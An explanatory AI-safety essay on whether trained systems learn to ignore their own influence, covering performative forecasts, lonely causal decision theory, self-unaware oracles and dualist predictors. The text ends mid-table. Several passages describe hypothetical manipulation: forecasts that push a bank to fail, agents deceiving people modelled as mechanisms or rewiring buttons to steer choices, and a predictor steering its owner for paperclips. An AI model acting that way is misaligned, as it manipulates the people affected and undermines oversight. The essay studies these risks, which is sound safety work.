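# Is it simpler for a trained AI to ignore its own influence on the world?

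## What influence-blind reasoning is and why inductive bias might decide it

An AI system affects the world through its outputs. A published forecast changes what its readers do, and a recommendation changes what a user watches next. Influence-blind reasoning is any way of choosing outputs that ignores some or all of these effects. A system using the opposite approach, a full consequentialist procedure, predicts everything that would follow from each possible output, including the effects on people and on its own future, and picks the output with the best expected result. AI safety researchers disagree about which approach a trained system will end up using. Both often fit the training data equally well, and the outcome then depends on inductive bias, which is a training process's tendency to pick some solutions over others that do just as well on the data.

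Outputs that change what they describe are common. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on them, gives the example of a navigation system that names the fastest route after a concert. Enough drivers follow the advice to clog the road, and the route is no longer the fastest. A bank's credit model can have the opposite effect, since a customer with a high predicted risk of default may have to pay a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. People also adapt to predictions about themselves. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same choice in five consecutive rounds and learned after each round what an AI had predicted. When the AI always predicted "two-boxing" (taking both of two boxes instead of only one), its accuracy rose significantly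 over the rounds, although the AI itself had not improved. The effect is not automatic, since accuracy stayed roughly level when the AI always predicted the other choice.

### Causal graphs, world models and self-models

A causal graph is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. To find out what a variable affects, one intervenes by setting its value by hand, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and following the arrows to see what changes. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) add two kinds of node. A decision node is a variable whose value the agent chooses, and a utility node is a quantity the agent tries to make large. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses which posts to show. The posts affect clicks both directly and through the user's opinions.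 Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with a single decision can give the agent an incentive to control a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. The recommender's graph has such a path through the user's opinions, and an influence-blind recommender would choose its posts as if that path were missing.

The graph describes the real situation. A system's world model is its internal representation of how the world works, which it uses to make predictions, and it may not match the graph. The part of a world model that describes the system itself is a self-model. Self-identification is the further step of treating whatever the self-model describes as the thing now producing the output. A system can have a self-model without taking this step. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a proposal for a question-answering AI with no concept of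 "me", gives the example of a system running on a supercomputer in Mexico. The system could learn from news stories that an AI project uses that computer, and still never conclude that it is that project.

Neural networks learn their world models by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. Many parameter settings can reach the same low loss, just as a straight line and a bending curve can pass through the same five points. Many researchers suspect that gradient descent favours simpler solutions. One way to define simplicity precisely is description length, the number of bits needed to write a procedure down in a given language. The choice of language matters because a procedure that is short in one may be long in another.

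### Cutting an influence and leaving it out

A system can be blind to its influence in two ways, and their costs differ.

In blindness by cutting, the world model includes the system's influence, but a further step removes it when the system makes a decision. One example is lonely causal decision theory (LCDT), under which an agent decides as if its action could not affect any agent's decision. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give cutting a general mathematical form in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into ordinary variables and "delicate" ones, such as a user's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They then score each action only by the effects that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variables. The calculation sets the delicate variables to the values they would have taken under some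 default action. A recommender that maximises this score cannot raise it by shifting anyone's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it may still shift them systematically as a side effect.

In blindness by omission, the world model never represented the system's influence, so there is nothing to remove. The self-unaware oracle is an example. Its world model could include a great deal about computers, newspapers and their readers without representing the effect of its present output on any of them.

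As a crude approximation, suppose that description lengths add up. Let W be the bits needed for a world model without the system's own influence, I the extra bits needed to represent that influence, S the bits for the search for the best-scoring output, and C the bits for the instruction that removes the influence at decision time. The full consequentialist procedure then takes W + I + S bits. Blindness by cutting takes more, W + I + S + C, because it represents the influence and then removes it. Blindness by omission takes only W + S because it never represents the influence. Whether blindness is simpler therefore depends on which kind is meant, and two people who give opposite answers may not actually disagree.

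The sum is too simple. If the training data are full of facts about AI systems and their effects on the world, a model that predicts the data well may have to include most of I anyway. Leaving out one implication of facts already in the model could even take extra bits. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a January 2023 post about AI systems that only answer questions, raises a similar worry for engineers. It contrasts two designs: an oracle that understands the real world but has the objective of predicting a different one, in which its answers have no influence, and an oracle whose world model lacks the fact that people will see its answers. The post rates the second design as safer but much harder to build, because a capable system might work out its own existence from information as slight as "machines can make predictions". That judgement is about what engineers can do on purpose, so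 it may not apply to what gradient descent does by default.

### A forecast that moves depositors

The difference between the procedures is easiest to see with numbers. A system states the probability p that a bank will fail, and a newspaper publishes it. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, so the true probability of failure depends on the forecast:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.75p

Without a forecast, the bank fails with probability 0.2. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) also uses a bank run as its example, and straight-line functions of this form in its simulations.

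The system's penalty is its squared error, which is (1 − p)² if the bank fails and p² if it survives. Weighting each by its probability gives the expected error:

f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(1 − 2p) + p²

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that the honest probability has the lowest expected error when a forecast cannot affect the outcome. Here the forecast does affect the outcome, so the honest probability may not have the lowest expected error.

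An influence-blind forecaster treats the chance of failure as a fixed fact about the bank and outputs 0.2. A self-consistent forecast matches the chance of failure after it is published, so it must satisfy p = f(p), and the only solution is 0.8. The full consequentialist looks for the p with the lowest expected error once the depositors have reacted. Putting f(p) into the formula gives an expected error of 0.2 + 0.35p − 0.5p². This peaks at p = 0.35 and falls on both sides, so the minimum is at p = 0 or p = 1. The error is 0.2 at p = 0 and 0.05 at p = 1, so the consequentialist forecasts 1.

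| Forecaster | Published forecast | Resulting chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-blind | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Self-consistent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Full consequentialist | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The forecast with the smallest error also makes the bank's failure almost certain. It is slightly dishonest, since it puts the chance of failure at 1 when the true figure is 0.95. Perdomo and colleagues founded this line of work with *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a model "performatively optimal" if it has the lowest error on the world it brings about, and "performatively stable" if it is the best response to that world. In the bank case, the self-consistent forecast is the performatively stable one. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, neither property implies the other in general.

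A forecaster could arrive at 0.8 without being a consequentialist. Suppose it is unaware of its own influence and sets each forecast to the failure rate that followed the previous one. Starting at 0.2, it moves to 0.35, then to about 0.46, and gradually approaches 0.8 without ever comparing possible futures. A forecast of 1 would be stronger evidence of consequentialism because it is much harder to reach by accident.

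The forecast in this example jumps to an extreme because its influence is strong. If the slope were 0.25 instead of 0.75, the forecast with the lowest error would be 0.15. That is still below the bank's chance of failure with no forecast at all, because a safer bank is more predictable. But some distortion is normal. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecast short of complete certainty almost never both minimises expected error and comes out true. In 948 random simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. These are toy models with straight-line responses, so the figure is at most a rough guide.

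Their bank-run function has three self-consistent forecasts, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected squared error is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so accuracy alone gives a forecaster no reason to prefer the world in which the bank probably survives.

### Why the training data cannot separate them

Now suppose that the system learns from historical cases, in which banks failed or survived and nobody published a forecast. The chance of failure is 0.2 whatever p the system outputs during training, so the expected error is 0.2(1 − 2p) + p². This is lowest at p = 0.2, where it equals 0.16. The influence-blind procedure outputs 0.2. The full consequentialist procedure also outputs 0.2, because an unpublished forecast has no effects. The two have the same error on every historical case, so more cases of the same kind would not distinguish them. They differ only when the forecast is published, in which case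 the influence-blind procedure still outputs 0.2 and the full consequentialist procedure outputs 1.

This tie holds only if the consequentialist recognises that historical cases have no readers. If it mistook one for a live case and output 1, its expected error would be 0.8, and training would quickly correct it. The consequentialist procedure that survives training therefore includes some way to tell historical cases from live ones, which the blind procedure doesn't need. How much this adds to its length depends on what else the system has already learned.

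*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) reports a small experiment with this structure. A network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies and learned only from episodes in which nobody saw its output. In the other episodes, the prediction partly confirmed itself, so a company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast earned 7.8 after a public forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden episodes and stayed above zero on the public ones, as expected of a blind forecaster. But the network's only input was the identity of the company, and it had no way to represent readers. The experiment therefore shows how a blind predictor behaves, but not what a system with a rich world model would learn from the same data.

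Training that scores each prediction separately does not determine whether a system ignores its own influence either. Myopia is indifference to some class of consequences, and *Open Problems in Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger) distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition. A system whose training never rewards it for later effects can still learn to consider them when it reasons.

Something other than the data must therefore determine which kind of reasoning the AI learns, and inductive bias is the obvious candidate. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* gives a short argument of this type. A system that truthfully reports its probability estimates and a system that maximises its score both have to compute the estimates, but the maximiser needs a further calculation to decide what to report, and that calculation does not raise its score in training. This favours honest reporting. The same post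 also considers an oracle blind to all of its influence unlikely to arise by default. The two claims are compatible, because a truthful reporter may model the effect of its forecasts on people without using that information to choose among forecasts.

A system that ignores its influence has no reason to manipulate anyone, but one that accounts for it may, even when its task sounds harmless. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that an adviser rewarded for accurate predictions has an incentive to steer the person it advises towards more predictable actions. Blindness removes the pressure to search for the output whose effect on people best serves the system's objective. It does not make the system harmless, since the blind forecast of 0.2 still raises the bank's chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.35.

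Researchers have defended at least four views about which kind of reasoning inductive bias favors. Some hold that any capable system will model its own influence anyway, so ignoring it takes extra machinery and the full consequentialist procedure is simpler. Others reply that blindness is the default, because nothing in data about everything else would lead a world model to include the learner. A third view is that once a world model contains a description of the system, the simplest arrangement is for the system to identify itself with that description. A fourth view is that systems that learn to predict or imitate never weigh consequences, so it is a mistake to think of them as choosing outputs for their results.

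## The case that ignoring one's own effects takes extra machinery

The argument that ignoring one's own influence is the more complicated procedure depends on C, the instruction that removes a system's influence from its world model when it makes a decision. The size of C depends on what it has to specify, and lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is detailed enough to check what that is.

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) proposed this decision theory as a target for AI design, not as a prediction about what gradient descent finds. They wanted to rule out deception but could not define it exactly, so they looked for a broader property that would exclude it. They chose a kind of myopia in which an agent ignores its effects on other agents' decisions and on its own later ones. The agent can still plan far ahead about everything else.

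### How LCDT works

An agent using ordinary causal decision theory (CDT) starts with a causal graph of its situation. For each available action, it sets its decision node to that action and follows the arrows to the utility node to calculate the expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

LCDT also starts from an accurate causal graph, including the system's effects on people. It then tags every node that represents an agent's decision, including the system's own future decisions. Next it finds each path from the present decision to a tagged node and cuts the last arrow on that path. For example, if a forecast appears automatically on a website that depositors read, LCDT keeps the arrow from the forecast to the website but cuts the one from the website to the depositors' decision.

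The depositors' decision now lacks an input, so LCDT supplies a prior over the agent's own action, meaning a fixed set of probabilities for what the agent might do. It averages the depositors' response over those possible actions, so the result no longer depends on the action the agent is considering. The agent then maximises expected utility in the edited graph, as CDT would.

In the bank example, the agent's forecast depends on its prior. The true chance of failure after a forecast p was 0.2 + 0.75p. Let m be the average forecast under the agent's prior. In the edited graph, the chance of failure is 0.2 + 0.75m whatever the agent publishes. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals that fixed chance, so the agent publishes 0.2 + 0.75m. If the prior puts all its weight on a forecast of 0, the agent publishes 0.2. If the prior treats every forecast between 0 and 1 as equally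 likely, m is 0.5 and the agent publishes 0.575. If the prior has to match what the agent actually does, m equals the published forecast, and both are 0.8. In none of these cases does the agent have a reason to push its forecast to 1, as the full consequentialist does.

Shimi and Hubinger note that the prior makes no difference in their own test problems. For it to matter, they say, the agent's action must reach some later node by a path with no agent on it, and another agent affected by the action must also influence that node. The bank forecast meets both conditions, because the penalty depends directly on the forecast and also on what the depositors do.

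LCDT gives up some ability to gain safety. In one test problem, a person gives the agent 1 point for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. The LCDT agent is indifferent between the two answers, because in its edited graph nothing it does can change the person's verdict. For the same reason, it could not ask someone to open a door. When the score depends directly on whether the answer is right, with no person judging it, LCDT has no links to cut and behaves like CDT.

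### What each step adds

| Step | Part of CDT? | What LCDT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Build a causal model | Yes | A requirement that agents' decisions have nodes of their own |
| Tag agents' decisions | No | A test for what counts as an agent |
| Cut the last links | No | A rule for tracing paths and deleting arrows |
| Fill the gaps | No | A prior over the agent's own actions, and an instruction to average over it |
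| Maximise | Yes | An instruction to use the edited graph for decisions and the accurate one for learning |

A programmer could write the cutting rule in a few lines, but the test for agents might be much longer, since nobody has a precise definition of an agent.

The details of the rule matter too. Shimi and Hubinger tried a variant that lets influence pass through one decision node before the cut. An agent using it behaves deceptively in a test that LCDT passes, and modifies itself in most of the problems that allow it to. They also tried cutting the links between all agents, instead of only those that start from the system's own decision, but the resulting agent can no longer model people who influence one another. A training process that arrived at a rule roughly similar to LCDT could therefore produce a rather different agent.

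### Why an accurate model works against the cut

A system that learns a causal model has a general way to find out what affects what. One commenter on the post argued that the same reasoning would reveal a missing link wherever LCDT had cut one. A website's effect on its readers is one of thousands of ordinary regularities in the model. Keeping it out of decisions requires an exception that holds however the system comes to describe the situation.

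Another commenter gave examples of how it might fail. An agent could accept that it cannot influence people and still find useful inputs to certain "deterministic biological neural nets". It could accept that it cannot influence its future self and still see a benefit in changing some logic gates in a processor. Or it could notice that when similar agents did X, people did Y in 90% of cases, and rely on that statistic. In each case, the agent still takes its influence into account, but describes it in a way that the test for agents misses. Shimi and Hubinger concede that if the model represents a person as a mechanism with no single part that is an agent, LCDT allows the system to deceive that person.

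Even with a perfect test, the system could still control the result of a person's choice. Suppose someone is about to press button A or button B, and the system can swap the wiring. LCDT cuts the link from the system to the person's choice, but not the link from the system to what the buttons do, so the system can predict which button the person will press and wire the buttons accordingly.

Joe Collman, also in the comments, showed that the edited model can contradict itself. In his example, an LCDT agent is near a person flying a kite. The agent can remark on the weather or burn the kite, and the person can move the kite left, move it right or gesticulate angrily. Suppose the agent's prior probability of burning the kite is 10%. In the edited model, the person then has a 90% chance of having all three options, whatever the agent does. When the agent considers burning the kite, the physical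 part of its model contains ashes, but the part about the person still includes a 90% chance that the kite can be flown. If the person is equally likely to choose each available option, the model gives a 60% chance that the person moves a kite that no longer exists.

Collman concluded that the agent must either predict that burning the kite does nothing or use an inconsistent model. He thought the problem was general, because almost any action with consequences changes what somebody can do later. An agent that assumes it has no influence on other agents would therefore have to assume it has nearly no influence on anything to keep its model consistent.

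He also pointed out that the result depends on how someone drew the graph before the cut. One graph might derive the kite's existence from whether its owner can fly it, and another from whether the agent burned it. The two graphs agree while all the links are in place, but after the cut the kite survives in the first and burns in the second. The same problem arises for an agent that considers deleting itself to free up memory. Deletion looks useful if an arrow runs straight from deletion to free memory, but the cut removes that benefit if the path goes through the memory used by the agent's future self.

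This dependence matters more for description length than the contradiction. A short program can be inconsistent, but a program whose behaviour depends on how the graph is laid out needs a rule for laying it out, and the length of that rule counts toward C. Collman suggested a rule in which the agent immediately predicts how the action would change every agent's options, treats that prediction as part of an agent, and derives all other consequences from it. This seems to remove the contradiction, but the agent then predicts that most of its actions achieve very little.

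### Whether there is a natural place to cut

A related dispute is whether any simple rule can separate the reasoning people want from the reasoning they fear. Hubinger (2021) proposed a plan for making advanced AI safe with current machine learning methods in *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*. The first step is to find a simple, natural class of agents that are capable enough to be useful and never have a reason to deceive. His best guess was an agent that cares only about its next action.

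His main example was an agent whose goal is to produce the action that HCH would produce. HCH is an imagined process in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated people, who can consult further simulated people. To imitate HCH well, the agent might have to reason about events years away, but only to work out what HCH would do. It would not choose its action to bring those events about.

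Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this opening step was the hard part of the plan. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, attributed to him the principle that a system whose plans succeed in producing specific, distant results must have reasoned about distant results, and Yudkowsky endorsed it. On this view, a myopic system that produces such results has the dangerous reasoning somewhere in it.

A commenter, dxu, took the argument further, but was trying to speak for Yudkowsky and not necessarily giving a personal opinion. dxu argued that deception and useful planning both come from reasoning about how to get results. The line between wanted and unwanted strategies depends on human values, so a filter that separated them would have to be about as complex as those values. TekhneMakre similarly argued that a system that imitates someone well has to organise its own thinking strategically and reason about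 consequences in general, so a system that is "only trying" to imitate belongs to a very unnatural class.

Hubinger answered dxu that he wanted to choose something non-deceptive to imitate, rather than filter out deception. This is a fair answer about design, but he conceded more about what happens by default. TekhneMakre had argued that a system able to understand distant consequences would, by default, come to have values about them, and Hubinger agreed "by default but not by necessity". He also told Richard Ngo that simply training a system to imitate HCH would most likely produce one with some other goal that happened to fit the training data. He claimed that a myopic agent could be simple enough for a carefully designed training process to find. Even if he is right, ordinary training could still favour something else.

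The argument about human values applies to a filter that removes harmful influence and keeps helpful influence, so it proves less about LCDT, which removes both. A crude rule like LCDT's can be much shorter than an exact one. But letting the agent ask someone to open a door would require exceptions, and those would depend on human values in the way dxu described.

### What capable agents must have learned

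The argument assumes that a capable system already represents its own effects. In the same discussion, the commenter TurnTrout gave an informal reason to think it does. Someone who reliably reaches a shop when either of two roads may be closed has to act differently depending on which is closed, and so has to be sensitive to facts about the roads. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved theorems of this kind, but their assumptions differ and only one concerns the effects of an agent's actions.

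Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied agents that perform well after changes to their environment. The changes they allow are interventions that alter a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, such as shifting the position of an object, and random mixtures of such interventions. They prove that, for almost all the decision tasks they consider, knowing an agent's best policy under every such change is enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, we can still reconstruct them approximately, with an error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

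The theorem requires that the best policy depend on the state of the environment. It also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not influence the environment, such as classifying images, so it does not apply to a published forecast that changes what depositors do. In the earlier sum, the theorem supports the need for W, the model of the rest of the world, but not the need for I, the representation of the system's own influence.

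In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) studied agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can fully observe the current one. It can reach every state from every other, it has at least two actions, and the probabilities of what happens next given the state and action stay the same over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

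Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, when n is greater than 1, the agent's policy determines an estimate of P whose error is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, this limit is about 0.75 for goals of two steps, 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.03 for goals of 501 steps. So an agent that succeeds at long sequences must have accurate information about what its actions do, even if it fails fairly often.

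The proof gives the agent choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a maintenance robot might have to choose between repairing a machine and finding an engineer. Its choice reveals which goal it treats as more likely to succeed, and enough such choices determine the probabilities.

If the state includes the beliefs of the people around the agent, these probabilities include the agent's influence on people, so the agent cannot be blind to that influence by omission. It cannot be an LCDT agent either, at least when some of its goals require other people to act. An agent that cannot ask someone to open a door will fail at goals that depend on it, and so will not meet the theorem's standard of competence. Under these conditions, an agent that meets the standard must take its influence on people into account, whatever the inductive bias of its training.

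Richens and colleagues also prove a result that counts against this case. They call an agent myopic if it only has goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action, which differs from LCDT's use of the word. Even an optimal policy for such an agent places no useful limits on the probabilities. This makes some sense, because the agent only needs to know which action is best, and many sets of probabilities can make the same action best. A forecaster that receives a separate score for each forecast looks more like this agent than like the maintenance robot, so the theorems give no reason to expect that it has learned how its forecasts affect people.

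The result has limits even for agents with long-term goals. It shows that the information is present in the policy, but not that the network contains a separate world model or searches through one to make decisions. The relative error can also be very large for unlikely transitions, so an agent may never learn its rarer effects. Real environments are also neither finite nor completely observable.

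### Replies on LCDT's behalf

Hubinger accepted that LCDT takes "a bunch of bits" to specify because it has to define what an agent is, and he did not expect a final solution to look much like it. But he concluded that if LCDT works, specifying myopia is no harder than specifying agency, and that there may be shorter ways to specify myopia.

A world model may also already contain the concept of an agent. Shimi and Hubinger think this is likely for large language models, which have to reproduce a lot of text about people and their decisions. The tagging step would then need only a pointer to the existing concept. Picking out one concept from a million takes about 20 bits, which is tiny compared with the length of any useful world model.

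If this reply is right, tagging adds much less complexity, but it still takes more than a pointer to a concept. A concept good enough for understanding text may fail on the cases above, such as a person described as a mechanism. It may also fail on the system's own computations. Collman objected that an LCDT agent that tried to simulate HCH might create something agent-like inside itself, then reason badly about that thing because it could not expect to influence it. Hubinger agreed this was a real concern. The agent would need to know which of its internal computations to label as agents.

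Shimi and Hubinger also responded to the argument about missing links. An LCDT agent learns with an accurate model in which its actions affect people. Links are cut only at decision time, in an edited copy of the model that lacks the information needed to discover the cuts. The agent would not choose to stop using LCDT either, because the edited copy shows no benefit from changing its own future decisions.

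I find no flaw in this as an account of why the agent would be stable.

It does less to reduce description length, because the program has to maintain two versions of the model and switch between them. It also assumes a clear boundary between learning and deciding. One commenter pointed out that capable reasoning takes many steps, each of which requires choosing what to think about next. An agent that expects to do nothing after the present moment has no reason to begin a long line of thought, but if it expects to go on reasoning as it does now, long-term planning returns. Shimi and Hubinger called this a fair concern for agents that solve problems directly, and argued that LCDT is better suited to simulating other systems.

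To explain the kite example, Koen Holtman, who had developed a framework called counterfactual planning, described an LCDT agent as having an accurate model of the world and making a deliberately inaccurate copy, the planning world. The agent finds the best action in the planning world, then takes that action in the real one. After the fire, the planning world contains a person who mimes flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. This is strange, but the agent can still use a causal model to score it. Collman accepted that the models were coherent in their own terms but still worried that a bad model would lead to bad decisions, and Holtman agreed that it could.

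On Holtman's reading, the contradiction no longer counts against LCDT as a workable procedure. His reading also makes the extra machinery easier to see, since the full consequentialist procedure doesn't need the planning world. He listed several things that LCDT leaves unspecified, including which past events the prior may take into account and how to find the decision nodes in an opaque learned model, where a single node might cover people, vases and conveyor belts. A complete program would have to settle all of them. Holtman still thought that imperfect tagging of decision nodes would suppress some kinds of manipulation, so a rough version might be worth having.

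### How much extra length survives

The answer depends on how selectively the AI ignores its effects. Holtman compared LCDT with counterfactual oracles, the kind of system that Armstrong and O'Rorke trained on episodes in which nobody saw its output. LCDT breaks the last link in each causal chain that leads to a person's decision, while a counterfactual oracle breaks the first link, between its output and everything the output might affect. Breaking the first link doesn't require identifying agents, tracing paths or deciding whether a kite is part of its owner's options.

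Even allowing for these replies, LCDT needs some extra machinery. The cutting rule is short and the concept of an agent may add almost nothing to the program's length, but the program still needs a prior, a way of dividing the world into nodes and some protection against descriptions that hide the agents. Together these probably add far less length than the world model, but they could still determine which procedure training finds. If each extra bit halved a procedure's chance of being found, ten extra bits would make it about a thousand times less likely. Whether gradient descent penalises length in a similar way is a separate question.

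C may be only a few bits for complete blindness. The bank forecaster could predict what would happen if it published nothing, and report that. It already has to identify its own output to search for the best one, so it needs little more than an instruction to leave that output out of the prediction. The full consequentialist still needs bits to tell historical cases from live ones, so either procedure could be shorter, and the argument from extra machinery does not show which.

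All these comparisons assume a world model that already includes the system's influence. The theorems give no reason to expect such a model in a predictor scored separately on each answer, and without one, the consequentialist procedure would have to include I as well.

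## The case that a world model learned from data leaves the learner out

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a design proposal Steven Byrnes published in 2019, depends on the claim that learning to predict does not, on its own, give a system a concept of itself. If the claim is right, the bits that represent a system's own influence (I in the earlier sum) never enter its world model, so the question of what it would take to remove them doesn't arise.

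Byrnes's system learns by predicting hidden parts of its data from the visible parts. He calls such a system self-unaware if its world model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects.

People would use the system by searching its world model. In Byrnes's example, they program it to output the least improbable scenario in which someone discovers a cure for cancer within ten years. The scenario might describe a university scientist who combines two therapies, and the users would then try the combination themselves. The system never needs to represent that somebody reads its answer.

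Byrnes's central claim was that no amount of third-person information yields a first-person perspective. He compared this to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is". An encyclopaedia could describe every computer on Earth, including the one that stores it, without identifying that computer as "me".

### What Byrnes took back

One of Byrnes's examples was an infinitely powerful computer running Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. He first wrote that the resulting world model would never contain the statement "I am a hypercomputer running Solomonoff Induction". He later added that the hypercomputer selects a predictive program, so the question is whether that program represents itself, and he no longer found the answer obvious.

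Gradient descent has no concept of itself, but we can't infer from this that the neural networks it produces lack a concept of themselves. Evolution has no concept of itself either, and it produced people, who do.

A commenter pointed out that Solomonoff induction is an odd case because it can't contain an exact model of itself. It includes only programs that a real computer can run, and no real computer can run Solomonoff induction. Byrnes replied that exactness didn't matter, since people have a sense of self without being able to simulate themselves. He wanted to keep the system from forming a much more modest belief, that it is a predictive model, probably running on hardware somewhere. A system with that belief could start searching the news for information about its hardware.

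Two years later, in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes called the term "self-awareness" his biggest mistake. He cared about whether any step in a system's processing becomes more likely because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Suppose engineers record a network's internal activity at one moment and have the network predict that record at the next. The network could learn to predict its own activity fairly well, and so have a self-model, but still be influence-blind because it never adjusts that activity to make the next prediction easier.

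Byrnes also conceded that the barrier he had compared to Hume's is imperfect. Some people believe our world is a simulation, and a few of them may try to influence whoever runs it, even though all their evidence comes from inside it. Byrnes thinks this would be harder for a pure predictor, because people already choose actions for their effects and only have to extend that habit to something outside the world. He suspects that nothing in gradient descent pushes a predictor to treat the effects of its own processing as relevant, though he says he has no rigorous argument for this.

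A commenter objected that training could produce such a system without rewarding it, because it was the simplest one that fitted the data. Byrnes answered that a model unable to plan in the real world should be simpler than one that can, and should predict just as well. The commenter thought planning adds almost no complexity to what a good predictor already needs, such as predictive models and a search over strategies. In terms of the earlier sum, they disagreed about how many bits S adds once W is in place, and neither had a way to measure it.

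Another weakness of the analogy with Hume is that his point is about what can be logically derived, and a learner doesn't have to derive its beliefs. It can guess that it is the machine in the news, and keep the guess if its predictions improve.

### Maxwell's dualist predictor

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on logic. The Predict-O-Matic is a prediction machine in a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski. Maxwell calls present learning algorithms "dualists", after Descartes's separation of mind from the physical world, because they look for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data. The machine's world model may well include an accurate predictor called the Predict-O-Matic, but only as one more object. Maxwell suspects that the machine would need "special code" to find itself in its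 world model and treat itself differently from other objects. He calls this differential treatment an "ego". In this report's terms, he accepts that a predictor may have a self-model but denies that self-identification comes with it.

Maxwell's introduction to a series of posts on the subject, *Predictions & Self-awareness*, draws on the mirror test, which an animal passes if it recognises itself in a mirror. His explanation is that the animal matches the reflection to an inborn sense of self, which evolution supplied for self-preservation. A predictor without that inborn sense has nothing to match the reflection to. He argues elsewhere that a system shouldn't understand networks just because it is one, since being a brain doesn't make anyone a neuroscientist. He also takes reports of "ego dissolution" under psychedelic drugs as a hint that thinking doesn't require an ego.

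These comparisons are only suggestive. The account of the mirror test is a conjecture, and the drug reports come from people who already had a sense of self before they took the drug.

Maxwell has a better argument about the order of events. A forecast doesn't exist until the machine has worked it out, so it can't be one of the inputs. A machine that tried to predict its own next forecast would have to simulate itself, and the simulated machine would have to do the same, without end. In practice it could only use a rough model of itself. Maxwell contrasts this with a stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, then realises that saying so in print will make investors sell. The analyst drops the column and looks for one that will still be true after people have read it, which is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't need.

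### Influence without an ego

A dualist predictor can still account for what "the machine" does to the world. In the bank example, suppose the predictor's world model includes a machine whose forecasts appear in the newspaper and, according to the records, average 0.35. The predictor then uses the earlier formula to put the chance of failure at 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 0.46, and outputs that number. An LCDT agent would give the same answer if its prior had the same average, but the dualist predictor needs no rule for cutting links.

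My earlier sum therefore combined a description of the influence with a flag that attributes the influence to the output now being considered. Maxwell's predictor may include the description, but it doesn't include the flag.

A predictor without the flag can still be unsafe. Bunthut, a commenter on Maxwell's post, imagined one with a false theory that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for a century. That depends on how much effort the owner puts into protecting them, which depends on the box's answer, so the predictor works out what a paperclip-maximising box would answer. Less secure records lead to more paper copies, and therefore more paperclips, so the box would give the lowest probability that fulfils itself. The predictor outputs that probability, which then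 turns out to be correct. This makes its false theory of the box true, even though it never identified itself with the box.

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy described a simpler case with no theory of the box. Each round, a predictor forecasts A or B. If it forecasts A, then A happens 99% of the time, and if it forecasts B, then B always happens. The predictor assumes that its forecasts change nothing and adjusts them to match the frequency of each outcome. If it forecasts B a fraction f of the time, B occurs with frequency f + 0.01(1 − f), which is slightly higher than f. The predictor raises f to match, which makes B more common again, until it forecasts B every time. If it started from f = 0 and re-estimated the frequency from fresh data at each stage, f would reach about 63% after a hundred stages. A system that leaves itself out of its world model can therefore still drift towards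 the most reliably self-fulfilling prophecy.

### What a self-model has to save

Whether a predictor acquires a self-model depends on whether the self-model improves predictions enough to make up for the complexity it adds. Description length can measure this tradeoff if it covers the data as well as the model. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a model gives the correct token a probability q, an efficient code can store that token in log₂(1/q) bits. The total description length is the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded using the model's predictions.

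Suppose a self-model adds k bits to the model and saves d bits on each of n tokens. The total gets shorter only if

nd > k

As an illustration, suppose the self-model takes a million bits (k = 10⁶), the training data contains 10¹³ tokens, and d is 0.1, which corresponds to raising the probability of the correct token from 50% to about 53.6%.

| Share of tokens that are self-referential | Number of such tokens | Bits saved | Shorter total |
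|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | Without the self-model |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁶ | Neither |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁸ | 10⁷ | With the self-model |

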